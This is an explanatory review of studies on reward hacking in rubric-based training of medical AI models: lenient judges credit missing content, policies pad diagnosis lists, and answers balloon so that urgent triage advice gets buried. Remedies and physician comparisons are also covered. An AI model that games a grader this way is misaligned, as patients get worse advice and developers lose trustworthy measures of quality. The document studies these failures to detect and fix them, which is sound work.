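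### Would doctors agree with the reference judges?

The exploitation rate relies on three AI models as the authority on whether an answer meets a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with expert graders on about 3,200 verdicts each in medicine and science, and the three scored between 79.4 and 81.3 in macro-F1. They describe this as within the range of agreement between human graders. Treating a unanimous rejection by the three models as a "fail" scored 80.5 against the medical experts and 80.3 against the science experts.

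GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so on this test the reference judges matched the experts no better than the strong training judge did. The answers also came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained to score well with a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because one reference judge's acceptance is enough to clear a credit. That holds only if at least one of those judges is no stricter than a doctor would be. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) gives a reason to worry that they may all be stricter. To choose a judge for testing a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, Ren had five models grade 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already labelled.

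| Judge | Agreement where physicians agreed | Share credited of criteria physicians marked met | Share credited of criteria physicians marked not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits everything | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 55.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 84.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 18.1% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement with physicians, yet it credited more than half of the criteria they rejected. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the criteria physicians accepted. If newer models are as strict as GPT-5, a doctor would have accepted some of the credits that Mahmoud and colleagues count as wrong.

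The figures for GPT-OSS-120B suggest the opposite. It credited nearly a third of the criteria that physicians rejected, but Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges objected to few of its credits. The two studies used different answers and rubrics, and disagreements among physicians inflate the error rates in Ren's last two columns. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B may be lenient in some of the same ways as the reference judges, and comparing AI models with one another can't reveal leniency they share.

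How lenient an AI judge appears also depends on which doctor it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges accepted more answers than the stricter clinician did on a sample of 50. Only three of the four were more lenient than the clinicians' consensus, and the difference was weaker still against the most lenient clinician.

The rise in exploitation within the weak-judge runs is more reliable than any single exploitation rate, since the same reference judges graded the start and the end. But each setting had only one training run, and the paper's confidence intervals cover the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. Repeats at 14 and 32 billion parameters give some support to the result for the weak judge in medicine, but the other three settings had no such repeats.

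### Six kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the reference judges, then wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed. They grouped these sentences into six types and had a smaller model sort the cases by type.

One invented answer can illustrate all six. A man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks what he can take for back pain. The policy outputs: "Take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. Painkillers can interact with warfarin, so watch for nosebleeds and bruising, and have a full blood count next week. Your clinic will keep an eye on your results."

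| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | Why the answer fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two requirements missing | 32.9% | Recommends paracetamol and gives the maximum daily dose | Gives no dose |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Names at least three signs of bleeding | Names two |
| Unstated content inferred | 17.9% | Tells the patient to inform his clinic about the new painkiller | Mentions the clinic but doesn't tell him to contact it |
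| Supporting reason missing | 16.6% | Advises against ibuprofen because it can cause stomach bleeding | Gives no reason |
| Related concept accepted | 8.3% | Recommends an INR test, which measures how quickly blood clots | Recommends a blood count, which measures something else |
| Topic accepted in place of the claim | 21.1% | States that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | Says only that painkillers can interact with warfarin |

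A judge that made all six mistakes would give this answer full marks, though a strict reader would give it none. It doesn't tell the patient the dose limit, the right test or the warning about the drug he has been told to take. A quick reader might still find it sensible, since nothing in it is plainly false.

Mahmoud and colleagues class the first two types as partly met compound criteria (36.0% of the wrong credits), the middle two as implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%) and the last two as imprecise matching (29.4%). More than a third of the wrong credits therefore went against the grading prompt's explicit instruction to credit only criteria met in full. Repeating that instruction more firmly seems unlikely to prevent these errors.

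The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of AI models that grade against rubrics, not quirks of GPT-4o-mini. If they are right, switching to a better judge will make the same kinds of errors rarer without removing them. Developers could look for these errors in a policy's early answers, since the types that later cause damage already appear there.

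The medical policy seems to have written more and more answers that nearly met a criterion, whereas the policy in the arithmetic experiments with planted keywords came to rely on one trick. The evidence is fairly coarse. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to describe each failure without mentioning any medical content, so the six failure types can't show whether errors shifted from, say, lifestyle advice to drug doses.

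### Deleting the required content

Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether a judge's credit depends on what an answer contains. They use the term "vacuous credit" for a high score on a criterion when the required information or action is entirely missing, as in the stent example. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. In one version, it removed everything that met the criterion but kept the general remarks around it. In the other, it did the reverse.

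GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers after the required content was removed, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When only general remarks were removed, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the rate by only about 11 percentage points more than removing general remarks did. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to remove would make the judges look worse than they are, but GPT-5.5 would have had to leave in a lot of it to explain figures this high.

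Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. This was worse than in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where the reference scores rose first. Vacuous credit persisted throughout training but did not clearly grow, so it may account for only part of the decline.

Judges seem to be much worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on clinical notes that AI tools draft from consultations. The notes came in pairs that differed by a single error, and the test was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.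 Rewording the prompt and taking votes made little useful difference. Physicians don't seem to share this weakness, since reviewing doctors in an earlier experiment that the paper cites caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped. Even then, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. A rubric gives the judge a list from the start, whereas Fox and colleagues had to build one in, but the deletion test shows that a list doesn't guarantee a careful check.

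### Making credit depend on content

Under Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. In the stent example, the judge might still mark the location criterion as satisfied, but it should give a zero for content because the answer contains no question.

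The same judge gives all three scores and could misread the answer each time, so the method adds a separate check. A small model is given only the policy's answer and answers multiple-choice questions about the facts of the case, and the policy earns extra reward when the small model is right. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

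The table shows accuracy scores on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench conversations that GPT-5.5 graded with physician-written criteria.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.83 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.24 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.23 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, achieved most of that improvement without changing how the judge awards credit. The same was true on PubMedQA, a test with fixed answers, where MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points but beat Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

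Tests of the separate parts also suggest that the content checks play a modest role. Removing them lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points, while freezing the rubrics' wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. The rewritten rubrics were not enough by themselves either, since retraining Qwen3-4B from the start with the finished rubrics raised its score by only 0.21 points. None of these scores directly measures how often the new reward still credits missing content.

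Other developers have tried simpler precautions. The training judge in *ConRub-Med* (2026) labels each criterion "correct", "wrong" or "missing", and is instructed not to accept content that is merely related. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems summarise clinical evidence, describes a check that takes almost no effort, which is to give the judge a blank answer and see whether it marks any criterion as met. On the first try, the judge marked a criterion penalising refusals as met in 14 of 30 cases. After the developers reworded that criterion, the judge marked all 745 criteria as unmet. A blank answer is a much easier test than Fan and Yoon's edited answers, which still sounded relevant, so passing it rules out only the crudest errors.

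### Lists of diagnoses that match too much

A policy can also gain credit by giving so many answers, or such broad ones, that one is bound to match. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 959 pathology cases. The policy reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue under a microscope, then lists up to ten possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them. A larger Qwen model checks whether the true diagnosis is on the list.

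The policy raised its reward in two ways. It added rare diseases to the list in every case because a few training cases involved them, and some of its suggestions were impossible for the patient's sex. It also gave diagnoses so vague that they covered many diseases, and the judge accepted them as matches. The judge was wrong only about the vague diagnoses. When a rare disease on a padded list is the true diagnosis, the judge is right that the list contains it, but the reward rule penalizes the wrong guesses too little.

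Hua and colleagues tried to make padding less profitable with a reward that depends on the position $i$ of the true diagnosis in a list of $n$:

$$R=\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{-k/\tau}}$$

This formula gives no reward to a list without the true diagnosis. The setting $\tau$, which controls how steeply the reward falls with position, was 0.8 for the initial list. If the true diagnosis comes first on a list of five, the reward is 0.715, and adding five rare diseases at the end lowers it only to 0.713. The formula therefore strongly encourages the policy to put its best guess first but barely discourages padding at this stage. For cases with test results, $\tau$ was 1.5, and the same padding lowers the reward from 0.505 to 0.487.

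They also introduced a penalty of 0.3 for any list with a diagnosis that contradicts the known facts, names a disease that doesn't exist, or is too vague. The judge uses the original case report to decide whether a diagnosis is too vague. Many reports name similar diseases that the pathologist ruled out, and a diagnosis that fits most of those diseases as well as it fits the true one is too broad to be useful. However, only 384 of the 959 training cases came with these ruled-out diseases.

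With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the policy listed an average of 9.56 diagnoses, close to the limit of ten. With the position-based reward, the average fell to 7.39. The policy's final diagnosis was also correct more often, rising from 31.4% to 38.2% of cases according to three reference judges. Hua and colleagues did not measure the effect of the penalty separately, so we don't know how much it reduced vague or impossible diagnoses.

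One human expert reviewed 50 cases and found the true diagnosis on the trained model's initial list in 68% of them, compared with 52% for an untrained model more than four times its size. The training evidently improved the model, but some of its old behavior remained. For a growth on a 96-year-old woman's eyelid, the trained model listed ten possibilities, eight of which began with "metastatic". They included "metastatic tumor", which covers most of the others, and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas don't spread. The true diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma, was not on the list, and the model named it only after test results revealed the virus that causes it.

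## Checklist scores that rise while medical answers get worse

A better judge gave far fewer wrong credits in the medical runs, but an answer can deserve its credits and still be worse than the one it replaced. For example, an answer that covers twenty requested facts over four pages may make the one the patient needed hard to find.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. They had the three reference models from their other experiments compare its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. Both ways of judging produced a winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

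When they had no rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. (Some changes differ by 0.01 from the ratings shown because of rounding.)

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
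| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a score of 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the drop means roughly one more false claim per answer.

The instructions somewhat favoured this result because they required judges to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medicine, but judges without it might have penalised long answers less.

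Training with a stronger judge made the overall rating fall less, but it still fell. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

The decline was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41 even as the HealthBench score rose. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria can't explain the ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them. A likelier reason seems to be that the policy's answers grew less on these questions (1.7 times as long, against 2.8 times on the others).

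### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions by what the judge has to check. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the reward weight. Most of these require a particular fact, and others require a list of items, a safety warning or a certain style. Criteria that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class.

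Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety warnings, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A typical safety-warning criterion is met when the answer recommends seeing a healthcare provider, which a model can do without knowing anything about the case.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers compared answers to the same question from different points in training, those that met more presence criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). This suggests the answers contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more claims, though the extra mistakes could still harm patients who act on them.

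Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics leave out too much. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. They present this as a plausible explanation and say their correlations don't establish a cause.

### Coverage up, appropriateness down

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline and attributes it to how the reward adds up the criteria. Its main experiments train Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The training judge is a model called Doubao-mini.

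Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the policy on two measures. "Coverage" is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each particular conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score under the general criteria of HealthBench Consensus, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria and neither set supplied reward, so the measures differ only in what they assess. The conversation-specific criteria resemble the training rubrics much more closely than the general ones do.

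Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and average appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports coverage, and a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

The policy's answers became about four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. When another user writes only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy's reply runs to 10,890 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One requires that any emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The other requires the reply to ask for the missing facts that determine urgency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

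The AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than clinicians, applied these criteria. It agreed with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench almost as well as the average physician did (macro-F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). It did worse on criteria about how complex a response should be (0.45 against 0.57), which matters because the trained answers are so long.

Appropriateness also fell when other judges scored the answers, but the size of the drop varied. It fell about 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8, with Doubao-lite, a model related to the training judge, and about 19 points, from 33.7 to 14.4, with GPT-5.6-luna.

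Both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they compared pairs without a rubric. In science, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 90%, excluding ties. The trained science answers were fuller and less focused, and the two judges weighted those qualities differently, so preferences expressed without a rubric still depend on which model is judging.

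Stopping early would not have helped much. When the researchers repeated the medical runs and saved the policy every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that when criterion scores are summed, points earned on some criteria can make up for points lost on others. Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the reply is graded on a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria in three groups. The most important one is the triage decision, which should be to have the baby seen urgently.

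| Group | Criteria | Answer A meets | Answer B meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Have the baby seen now; why fever is serious at this age; danger signs | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (misses the decision) |
| Care until then | Feeding; clothing; measuring the temperature | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Background | Common causes; likely tests; usual course; prevention | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Reward from adding up criteria | | 0.4 | 0.7 |
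| Reward from all-or-nothing groups | | 0.3 | 0 |

Answer A is short and tells the parent what to do, while Answer B is fuller but leaves that instruction out. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, adding up the criteria would give B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1, even though the judge has made no mistake.

With all-or-nothing groups, a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it. A then earns the 0.3 for urgency, B earns nothing, and the advantages swap.

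The same difference appears in what the policy gains by getting better at one criterion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that its answer meets criterion $i$. Under a sum, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward at a fixed rate, here 0.1, however the rest of the answer turns out. Under all-or-nothing groups, and if the criteria are independent, the rate is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=W_k\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

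where $R$ is the reward, $k$ is the group that contains criterion $i$, and $W_k$ is that group's share of the total weight. For the triage decision $W_k$ is 0.3. If the policy meets each of the other two urgency criteria 90% of the time, the rate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24. If it meets each of them only 20% of the time, the rate is 0.012. Isolated facts earn little, and the last missing piece of a nearly complete group earns a lot.

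To check what the ordinary additive reward would encourage, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases before any training and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3.

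### The dispute over the cause

The two papers therefore explain a similar decline differently. Mahmoud and colleagues point to failures that the rubrics never mention, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to the practice of adding up the scores for each checklist item. The second paper tests its explanation by changing one part of the training at a time. It also tests a remedy, ProRubric, in which an AI model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which the answer loses all credit for that group.

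The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
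| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, with one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 35.1 |

Verbatim grouping is the cleanest test of how the scores are combined, because it left every criterion unchanged. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by summing the criteria, so their wording can't account for the whole decline. Asking the judge to read the same checklist and give one overall score recovered 10.7 points, so strict groups aren't the only approach that helps. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well as the all-or-nothing version (36.3), so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

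Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point, so shortening them this much is not enough. The shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so the test doesn't show what would happen if answers stayed at that original length.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting model but does not correct the additive reward. With a coefficient of 0.01, it removed most of the gain in coverage and hardly improved appropriateness. At 0.04, it restored most of the appropriateness, but coverage was only 1.8 points above the starting model's.

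The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave none to formatting or duplicates, and penalised unnecessary tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3, so either poorly chosen weights aren't the main problem or this correction wasn't enough. The feverish baby example shows why reweighting might fail. Even if the triage decision counts three times as much as any other criterion, A earns 6 of 12 points and B earns 7, so B still wins.

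Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, with no reward. Here the answers came from RubricHub, where each had the highest rubric score of six candidates. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3, well above the untrained model, so neither the data nor high rubric scores are harmful in themselves. This comparison is looser than the others because the model had finished answers to copy. Fine-tuning also had side effects, including a loss of 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark.

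The added criterion supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. It requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the otherwise unchanged sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as verbatim grouping. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Mahmoud and colleagues don't count the criterion as part of their method because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a comparison of methods, but the gains still mean that part of the damage came from something the original rubrics had left out.

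The training judge applied the new criterion poorly, however, and mostly penalized length. It failed the untrained model's answers 54% of the time. Deleting the key sentence from the answers raised this only to 57%, while padding them with rubric terms raised it to 82%.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right for medicine, because fixing either the arithmetic or the omission recovers about a third of the loss, and fixing both recovers more. They hold less consistently outside medicine. On a separate set of general criteria, training with the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. In science, verbatim grouping and overall scores recovered at most 3.2 points.

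### Why the repaired policy still falls short

The model scored 36.8 after ProRubric training, which is far better than 26.0 but still far below its 54.1 before training. The 8-billion-parameter version also dropped, from 62.5 before training to 45.8 after ProRubric. The paper describes this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers leave most of the specific requirements unmet. AI judges comparing pairs of answers without a rubric disagreed about which model was better. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

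Part of the shortfall arises because ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, although it stops criteria within a group from compensating for one another. In the example of the baby, an answer that omits the triage decision but completes the other two groups earns 0.7, more than double Answer A's 0.3.

One published rubric from ProRubric grades answers about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It sorts 32 criteria into four groups. Recognising the emergency counts for 59 of the 233 points, and explaining the possible causes counts for 118. An answer that ignored the emergency could still get about three quarters of the reward.

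Strict groups also create a new risk of rejecting good answers. The emergency group in that rubric fails any answer that doesn't advise the patient about eating and drinking before treatment. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but leaves out this advice gets no points for recognising the emergency, though many doctors would presumably accept it.

ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. Combining ProRubric with the KL penalty of 0.01 gave the most balanced result of the reinforcement-learning runs. Answers from the combined run averaged 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The run kept a little under half of the coverage gained with ProRubric alone and lost only 6 points of appropriateness.

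### Charging for length

A test can also charge for length directly. Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a benchmark based on clinicians' real conversations with AI. As Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, describe the rule in OpenAI's scoring code, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains at the same rate below it:

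$$S_{\text{adj}}=S-1.47\times\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

$S$ is the ordinary score out of 100 and $L$ is the answer's length in characters. The 10,890-character reply about the baby's fever would lose 26 points.

The adjustment changes some conclusions about which models have improved. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models on medical answers without reinforcement learning, and all six then scored higher on HealthBench. After the adjustment, four kept about half of their gain and the other two scored lower than before fine-tuning. The largest model gained 9.9 points on the ordinary score and 4.6 on the adjusted one.

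A large gain in the ordinary score can therefore be hard to interpret. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model from the Korean company NAVER that was trained partly on rubric rewards. The model's score rose from 22.95 to 41.87 on HealthBench-Hard and from 37.92 to 50.20 on HealthBench Professional. These scores aren't adjusted for length, so they don't show whether longer answers account for part of the gain.

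Adjusting scores for length may also remove credit for useful content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models with prompts for concise, default or detailed answers. Scores rose with answer length, although the models were unchanged. But a model asked for more detail adds information as well as words, and the paper uses its length-adjusted scores to check the results, not to remove the influence of length.

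The length penalty is also subtracted from the total score, so an answer can offset it by meeting more criteria. Meeting a criterion worth 10% of the score makes up for 3,400 extra characters. Developers can also aim for the length that scores best. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made of several AI models, reports that answers under 2,000 characters scored worst on HealthBench Professional because they left out content the rubric rewarded. The system's developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

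Training on rubric rewards doesn't always produce long answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a medical model's answers shrank from an average of 683 tokens (word fragments) to 364, or to 425 when the reward came from human-written rubrics. *Health-SCORE* warns that short answers can still contain shortcuts. A length penalty would not catch a short reply that omits the triage decision.

### Changing the rubric during training

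Developers can also add the missing criteria as the policy's faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this by comparing pairs of answers during training and turning the differences into new criteria. This beat training on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8 percentage points on general benchmarks. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies the idea to a model that searches for sources and writes research reports. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu's method keeps adding negative rules against the reward hacking it detects. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this kind of criterion was scarce.

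*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines new criteria with a different way of counting them. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. If not, the judge looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or sharper criterion. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote a Python program. The judge then added a rule against programming scripts.

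Breaking any one of the new prohibitions reduces the whole reward to zero. When Li and colleagues averaged the prohibitions with the other criteria instead, results were worse on all three benchmarks, because the policy could offset a violation by scoring well on other criteria. This is separate evidence for the compensation argument, from everyday writing and instruction-following tasks instead of medicine.

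With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined, while with CARE it was still rising at step 300. But human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploited criteria when the judge had a reference answer, and with 67.1% when it had none. Without reference answers, CARE produced a policy that did worse on two of the three benchmarks than one trained on the fixed rubric. In medicine, someone would have to make sure the reference answers were right, and a mistaken prohibition would eliminate the reward for good answers.

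Developers of medical AI have begun to update rubrics too. The NAVER team rewrote each question's rubric during the last stage of reinforcement learning for clinical conversations, using the latest answers from the model being trained and reference answers from several other models.

However, *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that updated rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It proposes simulating how the policy might exploit a rubric, so that developers can fix the rubric before training starts.

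## What clinicians find when they compare the trained models

Nearly all the evidence of decline in the last two sections came from AI judges. Clinicians have also compared models trained on AI judges' rewards with other models, and in three studies they mostly preferred the models trained on those rewards.

### Training on simulated consultations

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations by text. The same kind of model plays the patient, from a script with a medical history, a personality and often a fact to hold back. In one script, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this swelling. She admits to taking "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if asked which one. After the conversation, the model being trained submits a diagnosis, a level of urgency,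 a management plan and a clinical note.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades the transcript and these documents in eight separate calls, each on a different topic. It can see the patient's script, including the correct diagnosis. The positive part of the reward is

$$R_{+}=3\left(\tfrac{3}{9}M+\tfrac{2}{9}D+\tfrac{1}{9}H+\tfrac{1}{9}C+\tfrac{1}{9}N+\tfrac{1}{9}S\right)$$

where each letter is an average score from 0 to 1, for management ($M$), diagnosis ($D$), history-taking ($H$), communication ($C$), the clinical note and other documents ($N$), and conversational style ($S$).

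Penalties subtract up to 3 points, with 3 for recommending something contraindicated and 2 for inventing clinical information. An otherwise perfect consultation with one contraindicated treatment therefore earns 0, the same as a consultation with the lowest possible marks and no violations. The policy can't make up for a dangerous recommendation by covering more topics, which it could do under the additive checklists of the last section.

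A consultation also starts to lose points at 30 turns, and the loss reaches a full point at 40. Liévin and colleagues report that without this penalty the policy asked about every possible symptom instead of following up on the likely causes.

The training set has about 57,000 invented cases. In 2,583 of them the patient is deliberately difficult, for instance by playing down the signs of a heart attack and resisting advice to call an ambulance.

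### The blinded comparison

For the main test, clinicians designed 299 new cases, and a panel of board-certified physicians reviewed a sample of 100. For each case, they read one complete consultation by the trained model and one by the untrained model, in random order and labelled only A and B. Both models ran inside the same system of prompts and tools, which Google had tuned on the untrained model. This should have favoured the untrained model.

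Three cases were excluded because the simulated patient had not followed its script. In the other 97, the physicians preferred the trained model 85 times (87.6%) and the untrained model 10 times (10.3%), with two ties. Accounting only for sampling error, the trained model's true rate would be between about 80% and 93%. The table also gives the mean preference, on a scale from −2 (untrained model much better) to +2 (trained model much better).

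| Dimension | Preferred the trained model | Mean preference |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | +1.21 |
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | +1.42 |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 75.3% | +0.93 |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | +0.89 |
| Naturalness | 47.4% | +0.56 |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | +0.53 |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | +0.33 |
| Accuracy (no invented facts) | At most 22.7% | +0.07 |

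The trained model's biggest advantage was that it asked more of the right questions. On safety, the physicians rated the two models' plans as tied in 54.6% of cases and preferred the untrained model's plan in only 3.1%. On accuracy, 77.3% of the ratings were ties, and the small average difference could be due to chance. The physicians did not find a drop in factual correctness like the one AI judges reported for Mahmoud and colleagues' policy.

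The physicians could check some facts because they had both the conversation and the note based on it. In one case, a 64-year-old man had twice lost his speech that morning, a possible warning of a stroke. The untrained model ended the consultation after five exchanges, and the reviewing physician noticed that its note listed medical conditions and medicines it had never asked about. The trained model asked about his conditions, medicines and family history over about ten turns, and the physician thought its history and plan were better. But the physician also wondered whether it is better in such an emergency to ask more questions or to send the patient to hospital at once. A reward for thorough history-taking could train a model to keep asking questions when it should send the patient to hospital.

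Tests with known diagnoses showed smaller gains. On AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated consultations, the trained model found the right diagnosis in 85.6% of one set of cases and 60.0% of another, compared with 81.4% and 53.5% for the untrained model. Neither difference was statistically significant. Board-certified oncologists also reviewed 100 cancer cases blind, though Liévin and colleagues report only their comments. The comments were mostly favourable, but the oncologists complained that the trained model often asked several questions at once, which might overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer.

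### Where the judge and the physicians disagreed

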